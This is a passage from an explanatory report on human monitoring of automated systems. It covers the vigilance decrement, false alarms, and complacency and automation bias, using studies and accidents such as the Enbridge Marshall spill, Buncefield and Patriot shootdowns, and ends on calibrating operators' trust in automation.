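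Thomson and colleagues made this argument in 2016 and tested it by asking people to spot the names of four-legged animals in a stream of words. For one group, they added the names of other creatures as lures, which produced enough false alarms to measure. When they compared only the targets with the lures, the apparent loss of sensitivity disappeared, but the shift towards caution remained. Other researchers replied that Thomson and colleagues had ignored much of the older literature. McCarley and Yamani (2021) varied the strength of the signal and fitted curves to the answers. They found lower sensitivity, more caution, and more lapses in which the person did not respond at all. The same method applied to another large data set showed lapses instead of a loss of sensitivity. In *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement*, Skinner, Cook and colleagues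 (2026) favoured increased caution as the explanation for one continuous task.

The best-established part of the vigilance decrement is therefore that people become more cautious about reporting a signal. Sensitivity probably also falls in fast tasks that load memory, but older estimates of the size of that fall are hard to trust.

### Tired, bored or simply adjusting

There are several explanations for why watchers change, and they make different predictions.

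| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Depletion: watching uses up a limited mental resource | Faster and harder tasks cause a steeper decline, and rest restores performance |
| Underload: too little happens, so arousal drops and the mind wanders | The task feels undemanding, and extra activity helps |
| Shifting effort: the capacity remains, but control over where it goes weakens | Feedback or an interruption restores performance without a rest |
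| Expectation: people learn that signals are rarer than they assumed | Caution increases while ability stays the same |

Underload was the standard explanation for a long time. Grier et al. (2003) countered it with the finding that people rate vigilance tasks as mentally demanding, even though the tasks are tedious. The decline also tends to be steeper when ordinary events come faster. This favours depletion over underload, because a faster stream of events is hardly less stimulating.

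Other results are hard to explain by depletion. A report on the years 1954 to 1960 from what is now the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit in Cambridge describes how an added task could help people on a long watch, which is odd if they are running out of mental capacity. Mackworth's telephone call and feedback improved detection without giving anyone a rest, which suggests that the capacity was still there. His exhortation failed, though, which suggests that people cannot redirect that capacity just because someone asks. Craig's 1978 analysis of 30 published studies supports the explanation based on expectation, because people began by reporting more signals than there were and gradually matched their reports to the true number.

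Experiments on complexity have had mixed results. One researcher gave people three displays to watch and saw the decline begin with the first signal. Others used between 6 and 36 sources and found little or no decline over several hours, although people missed signals throughout. Klein and Feltmate conclude that no single explanation will cover everything and several causes often operate together.

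That is probably right, but it makes it harder to design a machine that helps, because a depleted operator needs less work and an underloaded one needs more. We can infer from these experiments that a system that treats every missed signal as a sign of overload could take over more of the task and leave a bored operator with even less to do.

### Does it happen in real control rooms?

The psychologist Peter Hancock argued in 2013 that the vigilance decrement is "iatrogenic", a medical term for harm caused by treatment. People can attend for hours to things they have chosen and care about. In his view, they fail when someone else designs a dull display and makes them stare at it, and psychologists then blame human attention.

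Direct measurements from working control rooms are scarce, but there are good reasons to expect a smaller effect there than in the laboratory. The operators in the nuclear fieldwork adjusted their displays and paced their own work, which Mackworth's volunteers could not do. The volunteers were also watching for a double jump of the pointer, which is over in a moment, while most control-room alarms stay on until someone deals with them. Broadbent concluded in 1971 that detection does not decline for signals that stay visible. Operators are more likely to miss a slow drift that has not yet set off an alarm, especially if they have to remember what the reading was an hour ago.

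The problem first appeared among radar observers doing real and dangerous work, which counts against Hancock's argument. His argument is more convincing as a claim about causes than as a reassurance, because if poor design produces the decrement, an operator with a poorly designed job will still have it. Designers can make signals easier to detect. *Vigilance and Target Detection* lists stronger signals, longer signals, and matching sound and light among the things that help.

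### Nights and lost sleep

The decrement develops within minutes, but alertness also follows the body's daily rhythm and falls when people lose sleep. In the Cambridge research, one night without sleep harmed performance on long, dull tasks but not on arousing ones. If that holds in control rooms, a tired operator might handle an emergency well enough but be slow to notice that it has begun.

The usual laboratory measure of sleepiness is the psychomotor vigilance task, which David Dinges and John Powell introduced in 1985. A counter starts at unpredictable moments, and the person stops it as fast as possible. Researchers count slow responses as lapses, usually those of half a second or more. Even three minutes of testing can reveal the effects of partial sleep loss. But the test is a poor measure of whether someone can still diagnose a fault, and an operator can't easily stop work to take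 it. This is one reason engineers are interested in physiological signs of fatigue.

### Why most alarms can be false

Plants use alarms so that nobody has to watch every reading. An alarm also has a sensitivity and a criterion, but an engineer sets the criterion as a threshold. Rare faults create a problem that even a very good alarm can't avoid.

Suppose a monitoring system makes 100,000 checks, and there is a real fault in 1 of every 1,000. It detects 99 per cent of faults and gives a false alarm on 1 per cent of normal checks. Of the 100 faults it catches 99. Of the 99,900 normal checks, 999 set off an alarm. The chance that a given alarm is real is therefore:

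99 ÷ (99 + 999) ≈ 0.09, or 9 per cent

About ten out of eleven alarms are false, although the system is right 99 per cent of the time. Catching every fault would barely change that proportion. To make even half of the alarms real, the designer would have to cut the false-alarm rate to about 0.1 per cent. A threshold strict enough to do this will usually miss more faults.

The same arithmetic partly excuses the cautious watcher. In signal detection theory, the best cut-off is the point at which the evidence favours a signal by the ratio

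β = (chance of a normal event ÷ chance of a fault) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

and, for the equal bell curves used earlier, c = ln β ÷ d′. With one fault per 1,000 events and equal costs, β is 999. A watcher with a sensitivity of 2.0 should then set c at about 3.5 and would report fewer than 1 in 100 faults. A neutral criterion of 0 makes sense only if a miss costs about 1,000 times as much as a false alarm. In a control room it may well cost that much, but false alarms are part of every ordinary week and most operators never see the disaster.

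### Floods and crying wolf

A serious fault creates a different problem, because one broken component can set off dozens of genuine alarms. ISA-18.2, the American standard for alarm management in process plants, and its international counterpart IEC 62682 define an alarm flood as alarms arriving faster than the operator can effectively manage. The usual benchmark is more than 10 alarms in 10 minutes. The operator must work out which alarm points to the cause and whether a second fault is hidden among the others. The four US crews that failed to protect their coolant pumps faced many such alarms, although they also had very little time to act.

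The "cry wolf" effect is the tendency to ignore alarms, or respond to them late, after many false ones. The laboratory evidence for it is fairly strong. In experiments in the 1990s, James Bliss and colleagues found that most people roughly matched their response rate to the alarm's reliability. If half of the alarms were real, they answered about half.

False alarms seem to do less harm when operators can check the situation for themselves and routinely do so. Christopher Wickens and colleagues (2009) examined almost 500 alerts that warned US air traffic controllers of possible collisions. Nearly half were false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but there was no sign that they ignored real ones or reacted to them more slowly. Controllers had often begun to separate the aircraft before the alert sounded.

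### Seventeen hours at Marshall

On 25 July 2010, an oil pipeline burst near Marshall, Michigan. Enbridge, the Canadian company that owned it, ran it from a control room in Edmonton, Alberta. *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (2012), the accident report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), follows the control room staff through three shifts. Times here are Eastern, two hours ahead of Edmonton.

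The pipe broke at 5:58 p.m., in the last minute of a planned shutdown, and three alarms appeared almost at once. By 6:03 the operator, who was also responsible for three other pipelines, had received at least eight more, enough to exceed the usual benchmark for an alarm flood. One alarm came from software that compares the expected flow in the pipe with the metered flow, and it indicated a leak in the largest category. An analyst who specialised in this software attributed the alarm to column separation, a bubble of vapour that often forms in the line during shutdowns and startups. The alarm soon cleared, as these alarms do once the oil stops moving, and the operator stopped worrying, although the pressure at Marshall stayed at zero. The next shift lead later told investigators that nobody had mentioned the alarm to him.

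The night crew restarted the line at 4:04 a.m., and the leak alarm returned within eight minutes. A second analyst also attributed it to column separation. Enbridge's rules required a shutdown if column separation lasted longer than 10 minutes. The company adopted that limit after a 1991 rupture in Minnesota, when its staff had also suspected column separation and pumped oil into a broken pipe for more than an hour. This time the shift lead turned to an unapproved draft procedure that allowed extra time to fill the line. The operator told a colleague that the line either had drained or was leaking. He was pumping in about 396,000 gallons an hour, but the far end had received only 71,062 gallons in all. The crew stopped pumping at 5:03.

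The supervisor on call then asked the analyst to explain the missing oil. The analyst said it was filling the gap in the line. He called the alarm false because the software was unreliable during column separation. The crew pumped again from 7:20 to 7:52. At 11:17 a utility worker phoned to report oil running into a creek, and staff closed the valves on either side of the break a minute later. About 843,000 gallons had escaped, 81 per cent of it because of the two restarts.

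The vigilance decrement explains little of this. The operators saw the leak alarms promptly and passed them on, but everyone misinterpreted them. A system that only checked whether the operators were awake and attentive would probably have found nothing wrong, although this is an inference, since Enbridge had no such system. Fatigue may have contributed, because the first restart came at about 2 a.m. in Edmonton, during a 12-hour shift. The NTSB had the work schedules but no detailed record of when each person had slept, so it could not determine whether fatigue was a factor.

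False alarms explain much more. The second analyst said that three of every five calls in a typical shift were due to column separation. In Inside Climate News' *Enbridge Restarted Ruptured Oil Pipeline —Twice*, the pipeline expert Richard Kuprewicz said that 99 in 100 leak alarms were false. Real ruptures were so rare that few of the staff had ever experienced one, and the simulator they practised leaks on did not include the software's alarms. The NTSB considers it natural that the staff assumed column separation.

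But the operators were applying the base rate of the whole control room to one stretch of pipe. Line 6B had produced only three such alarms in the previous year, none near Marshall. Column separation usually forms where a pipeline climbs, and the land around Marshall is almost flat. The operators had the elevation profile and the alarm history available but accepted the explanation without checking either.

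The explanation also had a logical flaw. A ruptured pipe loses oil, which leaves a gap that the software shows as column separation. The software could therefore be expected to show column separation whether the pipe was intact or broken, so the reading was not evidence for the harmless explanation. The pressure could help distinguish the two cases. Suppose the chance of a rupture was 1 in 100 at first, and that pressure staying near zero after ten minutes of pumping is 20 times as likely with a broken pipe as with an intact one. These invented figures would raise the chance of a rupture to about 17 per cent, even before anyone considered the missing oil. Stopping the pumps would have delayed some deliveries, whereas the clean-up had cost more than $767 million by the time of the NTSB's report.

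Staff also took the lack of calls from the public as evidence that there was no leak. Residents had been reporting a strong smell to the emergency services since 9:25 the previous evening, but firefighters had searched for natural gas, found none and never called Enbridge. The morning operator looked back through the pressure record, saw the large drop during the shutdown and told the shift lead at once. At 10:16 the other shift lead asked a regional manager whether to send someone to walk the line. The manager thought it unnecessary because nobody had phoned to report a leak, and said he was happy for them to start the pipeline a third time.

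## Why do operators follow automation when it is wrong?

At Marshall the leak software was right, and the staff explained its alarms away. Operators also make the opposite mistake, accepting a machine's output when other readings contradict it or assuming all is well because it has raised no alert. Researchers use four terms for this. To see how they differ, suppose a nuclear plant installs an aid that alerts the operator when a steam generator tube leaks and names the leaking generator. The operator can compare its output with the radiation, level and feedwater readings.

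Complacency means checking automation less than its reliability warrants. If the aid misses one leak in twenty and the operator hardly looks at the readings, the operator is complacent, even in a month when nothing leaks. Automation bias means using a machine's output in place of seeking and weighing other evidence. It affects the decision itself, as when the operator sees "generator C" on the screen and accepts it without checking further.

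The other two terms describe the resulting errors. An omission error occurs when generator B leaks, the aid raises no alert, and the operator misses the leak even though the falling feedwater flow would have revealed it. A commission error occurs when the aid names C while B is leaking, and the operator isolates C. A complacent operator may make neither error for years because the aid is usually right, and an operator who opens every reading can still isolate the wrong generator.

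### The gauge that stopped at Buncefield

The British regulators' report *Buncefield: Why did it happen?* (2011) describes an omission error at a fuel depot north of London. Supervisors there filled storage tanks from pipelines and followed the levels on a screen. At about 3:05 a.m. on 11 December 2005, the gauge in Tank 912 stuck, so the screen showed a constant level while petrol kept flowing in. The tank's level alarms used the same gauge, so they could not sound. A separate switch should have stopped the flow, but it failed because nobody had fitted the padlock needed to hold its test lever in the working position. The tank began to overflow at about 5:37, and the vapour exploded at 6:01. The blast injured more than 40 people but killed nobody.

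For two and a half hours the tank was filling while its gauge showed no rise in level. Both facts were available in the control room, and together they meant that something was wrong. But the supervisors had got used to relying on the alarms to know when a tank needed attention. The gauge had stuck 14 times since the end of August, roughly once a week, which was too often to justify relying on it so heavily.

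This fits the definition of complacency, although the supervisors' working conditions explain much of it. They had one screen for many tanks, worked long shifts, and had little information about the flow in some of the pipelines that other companies controlled. An accident report cannot show how often operators looked at the tank level or how they interpreted it, but experiments can measure both.

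### Missing what the machine misses

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence of complacency. In four half-hour sessions, people flew a simulated aircraft on a desktop computer. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine monitored for system malfunctions, and they had to catch the ones it missed. For some participants the routine's reliability was constant, and it detected either 87.5 or 56.25 per cent of malfunctions. For others its reliability switched between high and low every ten minutes.

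After about 20 minutes, the participants whose automated routine had constant reliability were much worse at catching its failures. When monitoring was their only task, people caught the failures very efficiently, regardless of how reliable the routine was. Complacency therefore differs from the vigilance decrement, which appears when people have nothing to do but watch, because it appears when other work competes for attention and the automation seems to behave consistently. The two experiments had 40 participants in all, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

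Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick asked in 1999 whether people with an automated aid miss events they would otherwise have noticed. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes the same experiment in detail. Eighty undergraduates kept a marker on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map, and pressed a button when a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a waypoint. Half had an aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The experimenters told this group that the aid could be wrong or miss things, but the gauges and the map were always accurate.

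There were 100 events. The aid failed to announce six of them and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

| Average per person | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Missed, of the 6 events the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.92 | Not applicable |
| Correct responses to the other 88 events | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

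People with the aid missed about 41 per cent of the events it failed to announce, while people without it missed 3 per cent of the same events. Those with the aid also followed about 65 per cent of its wrong instructions, and only one participant followed none of them. But the group with the aid still did better overall, because the aid was right 94 per cent of the time on both announcements and instructions. Removing such an aid would prevent these errors but also lose the overall improvement, so whether to keep it depends on how much worse a missed emergency is than a missed routine event. The participants were students, and their errors had no consequences for them. A gauge they missed also returned to normal after ten seconds, whereas most faults in a control room allow much more time to respond.

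### Looking without seeing

Skitka's students may not have looked at the gauges. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) could check this because their simulator hid each reading until the participant clicked on it, and recorded every click. It simulated a space capsule's life-support system, which automatically controlled oxygen, pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity. When something broke, the participant had to identify the fault, order the right repair and keep the affected system stable by hand for a minute.

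In the first experiment, 56 engineering students trained for one long session and worked through five 40-minute blocks in another. A quarter of them had no aid. The rest had one of three aids. The first gave a diagnosis, the second also listed the actions to take, and the third also carried out those actions once the student approved. The trainers warned the students who had an aid that it was not perfect and told them to check its diagnosis before ordering a repair. The aid was right 18 times in a row and then gave one wrong diagnosis.

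Of the 42 students with an aid, 18 (43 per cent) followed the wrong diagnosis. Of the 14 who worked without one, 13 identified the same fault correctly. The type of aid made no significant difference (six, seven and five students out of 14 followed the wrong diagnosis), but quite a large difference could go undetected in groups that small. As in Skitka's experiment, the aid helped on balance. The unaided students got about 91 per cent of the 18 ordinary faults right first time. Including the last fault, they averaged about 1.7 wrong diagnoses each, compared with roughly 0.4 for the aided students.

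Complacency in the plain sense explains less than half of the 18 errors. Seven students had skipped readings that they needed. The other 11 had opened all of them, and those readings unmistakably contradicted the aid. On earlier faults, the students who later made the error had spent as long on each reading as everyone else. When the wrong diagnosis came, the students who caught it slowed down sharply, while those who missed it went on at their usual pace. (The extra time doesn't show that slowing down helps. People may slow down because they have already noticed that something does not fit.)

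Manzey and colleagues suspected that these students had looked without taking in what they saw, much as a driver can look straight at a cyclist and pull out anyway. To test this, they gave 88 other students the most automated aid and stopped the simulation as soon as each one had accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis. They then asked which readings the student had checked and what the readings were. Eleven students had accepted the wrong diagnosis:

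- Six had not opened all the readings they needed.
- Four had opened them all but could not correctly report what was there. Three of these remembered a normal nitrogen flow, as the aid's diagnosis implied, when the flow was in fact much lower.
- One knew that the readings contradicted the aid, followed it anyway and could not give a clear reason.

Of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis, only four had similar trouble remembering. Four people in each group is very weak evidence, and a questionnaire tests memory as well as attention. The three students might have seen the low flow and then remembered it as normal because they had just decided that it was. Still, the two experiments support the same conclusion, and deliberate disregard of the evidence seems to have been the rarest cause.

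Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, had already argued that complacency and automation bias are overlapping results of the same attentional process. An operator with several tasks has to divide attention among them, and it seems safe to pay less attention to checking an aid that has always been right. When nothing bad follows, the operator is encouraged to do it again. The operator may open fewer readings, or may keep opening them out of habit while thinking about something else. Parasuraman and Manzey found both complacency and automation bias in experts as well as beginners, and concluded that practice alone does not remove complacency.

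The second experiment did not support the part of this account that says every success makes the operator a little less careful. If that were so, errors should become more common as successes accumulate. Among students who had never seen the aid fail, six of 22 followed the wrong diagnosis after five correct ones, and three of 22 did so after 20 correct ones. The difference could be chance, and two hours may be too short for a gradual decline in care to develop.

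The 11 students who checked everything in the first experiment are the most troubling case for a system that monitors operators. Software that recorded only whether an operator had opened the right displays would presumably have rated all of them as careful.

### When is checking worth the trouble?

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in 2000 that researchers were too quick to call people complacent. An operator with many instruments cannot watch all of them constantly, so even one who divides attention in the best possible way will sometimes be looking elsewhere when something fails. Missing a failure therefore doesn't prove complacency. To prove it, researchers have to work out how often the operator should look and then show that the operator looked less often.

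A small calculation shows how much this depends on reliability. Suppose that checking a diagnosis costs 50, in lost time and neglected tasks, that accepting a wrong one costs 10,000, and that a check always reveals the error. Accepting without checking then has an expected cost of

(1 − reliability) × 10,000

| Reliability of the aid | Expected cost of accepting unchecked | Cost of checking | Cheaper choice |
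|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 100 | 50 | Check |
| 99.5% | 50 | 50 | No difference |
| 99.9% | 10 | 50 | Accept |

A sensible operator stops checking an aid that is right 99.9 per cent of the time, and will eventually accept a wrong diagnosis. This is a commission error, but it doesn't show that the operator was complacent. If accepting a wrong diagnosis cost 10 million, however, as it easily could in a reactor or a fuel depot, checking would be worthwhile even at 99.9 per cent, because the expected loss from each unchecked diagnosis would be 10,000.

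The assumption that a check always works also matters. If people who look miss the contradiction half of the time, checking automation that is 99 per cent reliable saves only 50 on average, exactly what the check costs. Inattention can therefore remove the net benefit of a check that would otherwise be worthwhile.

*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* applied this kind of reasoning to earlier results from a flight simulation with one automated task. Its model assigns a penalty to each pattern of looking, and the best pattern is the same however reliable the automation is. People with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than they could have, but they became more efficient over time, whereas growing complacency should have made them less so. These results give some support to Moray and Inagaki's doubt, at least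 about the claim that complacency builds up during a session.

Their argument leaves other results unexplained. Skitka's students estimated afterwards that the aid's instructions were right about 82 per cent of the time, when the true figure was 94 per cent. On their own estimate, and with the costs in the table, checking was worthwhile, because accepting an instruction unchecked would cost 1,800 on average, against 50 for looking at a gauge they knew to be accurate. The experiment had no such costs, though, and students taking part for course credit had little reason to care. The 11 students who opened all the readings and still followed the aid are harder to explain, because someone sensibly saving effort would skip the check, whereas these students made the effort and gained nothing from it.

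In *Human factors and folk models* (2004), Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel raised a more basic objection, that "complacency" only relabels the outcome it is supposed to explain. An investigator says the operator missed the failure because of complacency, then cites the missed failure as evidence of complacency. No evidence could count against such an explanation, and investigators who accept it tend to stop before asking about the screen or the workload.

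Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied in 2008 that researchers can measure such concepts independently and use them to make predictions that could prove false. In the life-support experiments, for example, Manzey and colleagues listed in advance which readings each diagnosis required and counted how many each student opened, regardless of whether the student was right in the end. By that measure, most of the students who made the error in the first experiment were not complacent, so the concept can fail to apply. The reply holds for laboratory experiments that record what each participant opens. Dekker and Hollnagel's complaint still holds for most accident reports, in which "complacent" often means little more than that the operator should have looked.

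### Too much trust, or too little effort?

Researchers also disagree about the underlying cause. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes two positions. Mosier, Skitka and their colleagues regard automation bias as a mental shortcut that people take because accepting the machine's answer requires less effort than working one out. Parasuraman and Manzey, as Jovchevski and colleagues read them, attribute it to excess trust, in which the operator believes the machine is more capable than it is.

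The two explanations call for different remedies. If operators are taking a shortcut, designers should make checking easier or skipping it harder. If they trust the machine too much, they need a more accurate idea of what it can do.

Skitka's students followed a machine whose reliability they underestimated, which counts against the simplest explanation, that people trust automation too much. But in earlier work by her group, believing that computers have superior judgement strongly predicted whether people would follow a computer's recommendation against the evidence. Jovchevski and colleagues report Skitka's explanation that all the evidence was in plain view in the earlier work, whereas people in her later experiments had to look for it, which made attention and effort matter much more than belief.

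A much larger experiment, which the *International AI Safety Report* cites as evidence of overreliance on AI, found signs of both causes. In *Bias in the Loop*, Jacob Beck and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people review annotations suggested by an AI. Some participants only had to flag a wrong suggestion, while others also had to correct it. Those who had to make corrections accepted more wrong suggestions, as the shortcut explanation predicts. The extra work probably caused this difference, because the experimenters assigned it at random. People's attitudes towards AI predicted their performance even better, and those who were sceptical caught more of the errors. Scepticism may not be the cause, though, because the experimenters could not assign attitudes and sceptical people may differ from enthusiasts in other ways.

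The effort of checking had a similar effect in the life-support simulator. Students completed 97.6 per cent of the necessary steps when two readings were enough to verify a diagnosis, but 91.1 per cent when they also had to operate a control and watch what happened. The drop was largest with the aid that carried out repairs by itself. Students using it opened the readings but tended to leave out the control actions. In *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, Romeo and Conti (2025) reviewed 35 studies with almost 20,000 participants. They also give the demands of verification an important role, alongside professional expertise and knowledge of AI. They conclude that the most promising intervention is to get users to verify for themselves, since explanations from the AI often fail to improve decisions.

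Jovchevski and colleagues suggest that the dispute is partly about two different forms of automation bias. In the "weak" form, people follow the machine without consulting evidence that was easily available. In the "strong" form, they know the evidence and defer to the machine anyway. Shortcuts would then explain the weak form, and excess trust would explain the strong one. The distinction is useful, but the life-support experiments fit it only partly. In the second experiment, six of the 11 students showed the weak form and one showed the strong form. The other four consulted the evidence but apparently never knew what it was.

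### Experts on real tasks

Nearly all of these results come from students or online volunteers, and professionals may do better. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, compared studies of people working with AI advice and counted nine that found automation bias and four that did not, although their list of the nine includes one study twice. Most of the nine either gave online workers a task in which they had no stake, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend, or gave trained people a task unrelated to their job. The few that tested experts on realistic work found much weaker evidence of bias. All four studies that found no bias tested experts on tasks that fitted their work.

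Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that much of the reported bias comes from participants who had no reason to try. This explanation is plausible and also applies to Skitka's students. But the studies differ in other ways, and many of those that found bias also asked people to predict the future, which is harder than checking a present fact. A dozen or so studies are too few to separate these influences, and none took place in a control room.

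Other evidence from professionals is less reassuring. Jovchevski and colleagues describe a 1992 simulator study by Mosier and others in which an automated checklist wrongly advised pilots facing an engine fire to shut down the healthy engine. Three quarters of them shut it down, compared with a quarter of those using a traditional checklist. In a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues, wrong AI advice made radiologists at every level of experience less accurate at reading mammograms. Mosier's group found in 1998 that experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors than less experienced ones. Expertise probably reduces automation bias when the expert has time and an independent view of the case, but it does not eliminate it.

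Patriot is a US Army air-defence system that tracks incoming objects by radar, classifies them and can fire without human input. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three aircrew. The Patriot crews were trained but under extreme pressure. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) summarises a 2005 review by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon. The board found fault with the system's displays and software, and with how the Army operated it.

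Army guidance made automatic engagement the default for Patriot. Critics faulted the crews' training for emphasising "rote drills" over judgement, and the system's good reputation from the 1991 Gulf War added to the crews' confidence. Kahn and colleagues conclude that crews became biased towards "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". In some of the incidents, the system proposed a misidentified target and a person approved it, with Patriot outside its automatic mode. In this arrangement, called "action with consent", the operator's approval is supposed to be the safeguard.

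The crews clearly made commission errors. It is less clear that automation bias caused them, because that would require the crews to have had other evidence they could use. The British inquiry into the loss of the Tornado found that Patriot had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radar, and that the aircraft had not answered the electronic query that identifies friendly planes. The crew had very little time to decide and no direct link to the wider air picture. They could have doubted the classification but had few means of checking it. The main failure may lie with the people who made the crew responsible for approving the decision but gave them so little information to judge it.

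Relying on the crew's judgement is also risky. The US Navy's similar system, AEGIS, leaves more of the decisions to people. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed nearly 300 people. AEGIS had correctly shown a civilian aircraft that was climbing, but the crew, who were fighting Iranian boats at the time, reported a military aircraft that was descending.

### Accountability and practice with failures

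Telling people to be careful is not enough. The students in the life-support experiments knew that the aid could be wrong and had instructions to check it. Adding a second person does not solve the problem either. In a 2000 study, Skitka, Mosier and colleagues found that pairs made both kinds of error as often as people working alone. Training that explained automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. This makes sense because a wrong instruction at least gives the operator something to check, while a missing alert does not.

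Accountability has helped in some experiments. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick told students that they would have to justify their performance afterwards. Those held accountable for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, made fewer errors of both kinds. When Mosier and colleagues tried something similar with airline pilots in 1998, it made no difference. Pilots who already felt accountable for how they used the automation did check it more and make fewer errors, but they may have been more conscientious to begin with. Professional operators already know that they will have to answer for an accident, so reminding them may add little.

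There is better evidence for letting people experience failures. In the second life-support experiment, half the students saw the aid give a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. When it failed again at the end, two of those 44 students followed it (4.5 per cent), compared with nine of the 44 who had not seen it fail (20.5 per cent). In the longer sessions, students who had seen the early failure also opened more of the necessary readings (97.4 against 92.0 per cent), and this difference lasted through all four half-hour blocks.

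Most of the benefit came from the students who had seen the failure recently:

| Correct diagnoses just before the final failure | Followed it, no earlier failure | Followed it, after an earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

After 20 correct diagnoses, the two groups differed by a single student. There are too few errors in the table to prove that the protection wears off, but the table also doesn't show that it lasts even two hours. In a control room it would have to last for months, so a plant that adopted this kind of training would need to repeat it, and these experiments don't show how often.

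The supervisors at Buncefield had plenty of practice with a gauge that stuck. Staff sometimes freed it by raising it to the top of the tank and letting it settle again, and sometimes called in a contractor. But they didn't learn from these repairs what would happen if the gauge stuck during a delivery and nobody noticed. A simulator exercise could have shown them by freezing the level display while the tank kept filling and every alarm stayed silent.

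## When does an operator's trust match what the system can do?

The life-support aid improved students' results overall but was sometimes wrong, so the students needed to match their trust to what it could do. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) reviewed the research on how people come to trust machines, and researchers still use its definitions.

### What trust rests on

Lee and See describe three kinds of information that can support trust. Performance is what the automation does, including how reliable it has been. Process is how it works, and purpose is why its designers built it. An operator might trust the hypothetical aid that identifies a leaking steam generator because it has been right in every exercise so far (performance), because it compares radiation readings in a way that makes sense (process), or because its designers built it for this kind of leak (purpose).

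An operator who knows only the aid's record can't tell when that record stops applying. One who also knows that the aid depends on the radiation monitors will doubt the aid when a monitor fails, even if the aid has never been wrong. Research on trust between people suggests that trust that has several bases is more stable than trust that has one, and Lee and See expect the same of trust in machines.

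People usually judge a new colleague by results first and come to have faith in their intentions later. With a new machine, an operator may read about its purpose before seeing it work. In a 1996 experiment by Muir and Moray, faith mattered most at the start. Lee, Yamani and colleagues repeated the experiment with undergraduates in *Revisiting human-machine trust* (2021) and found that faith was not the best predictor of overall trust. Both results are consistent with Lee and See's view that the order in which trust develops depends on what information people happen to get.

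### Trust in the wrong places

Calibration is the match between trust and capability. If an aid judges 90 per cent of leaks correctly and the operator expects roughly that rate, the operator's trust is well calibrated. Expecting more is overtrust, and expecting less is distrust.

An operator's trust can be about right on average but badly wrong for particular machines. Suppose three leak detectors are right 60, 80 and 99 per cent of the time, and the operator expects each to be right about 80 per cent of the time. The operator will believe the worst detector too often and the best one too seldom. Lee and See call this poor resolution, meaning that large differences in capability produce only small differences in trust.

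Specificity is how closely trust follows a particular function or moment. The same software may be excellent at holding a water level and poor at diagnosing a leak, so an operator who trusts or distrusts all of it equally has low functional specificity. Temporal specificity is how closely trust follows changes in what the system can do over time. At Palo Verde, operators had good reason to trust one of the radiation monitors only until the safety systems closed off its line.

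### The pasteurisation experiments

John Lee had run experiments on trust with Neville Moray before he wrote the review. Their participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant and could leave each of three controllers on automatic or operate it by hand. Lee's doctoral dissertation, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (1992), reports four experiments with this plant. He and Moray published some of the work in papers in 1992 and 1994.

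In the first experiment, a fault affected trust over several trials instead of all at once. After a temporary fault, trust fell and then recovered, though not completely. With a permanent fault, it fell until participants understood the problem and learned to work around it. A simple equation describes this kind of gradual change:

new trust = old trust + k × (latest performance − old trust)

Here k is the share of the gap between trust and performance that closes on each trial. If k is 0.2 and a controller's performance drops from 90 to 50 on some scale, trust falls from 90 to 82 after one trial, about 63 after five and about 54 after ten. An operator with a small k has low temporal specificity and keeps trusting a broken controller for a long time.

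In the second experiment, participants' use of the automation depended on both their trust in it and their confidence in their own manual control. They tended to choose manual control when their self-confidence was high and their trust low, and automatic control when the reverse was true. A statistical model that combined the two ratings with each person's general bias explained between 60.9 and 86.5 per cent of the variation in how much people used the three controllers. The model also used earlier values to predict later ones, so part of the fit probably reflects people's tendency to carry on as before.

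The third experiment confirmed the result with different faults. In the fourth, participants looked more often at the controllers they distrusted. This fits the link between trust and complacency, but the plant was a simplified simulation, so the experiments provide little evidence of how strong the link is in a working control room.

### How much reliance is right?

If self-confidence matters as much as trust, an operator can refuse to use a good controller just because they overrate their own skill. The right amount of reliance therefore depends on the operator as well as the machine. Suppose an aid is right 90 per cent of the time. Always following it helps an operator who would be right 80 per cent of the time alone, but it is overreliance for one who would be right 95 per cent of the time, because it makes their decisions worse.

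Both can do better if they know in which cases the aid fails. In this invented example, the aid does badly when a sensor has failed, while the operators do equally well either way:

| Diagnoses | Aid right | 80% operator right alone | 95% operator right alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 with all sensors working | 780 | 640 | 760 |
| 200 with a failed sensor | 120 | 160 | 190 |
| All 1,000 | 900 | 800 | 950 |

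If each operator follows the aid only when all the sensors are working, the weaker one gets 780 + 160 = 940 right and the stronger one 780 + 190 = 970. Both do better than the aid alone and better than they would unaided. They could not have done this by knowing only the aid's overall reliability, because the weaker operator would then always follow the aid and the stronger one would always ignore it.

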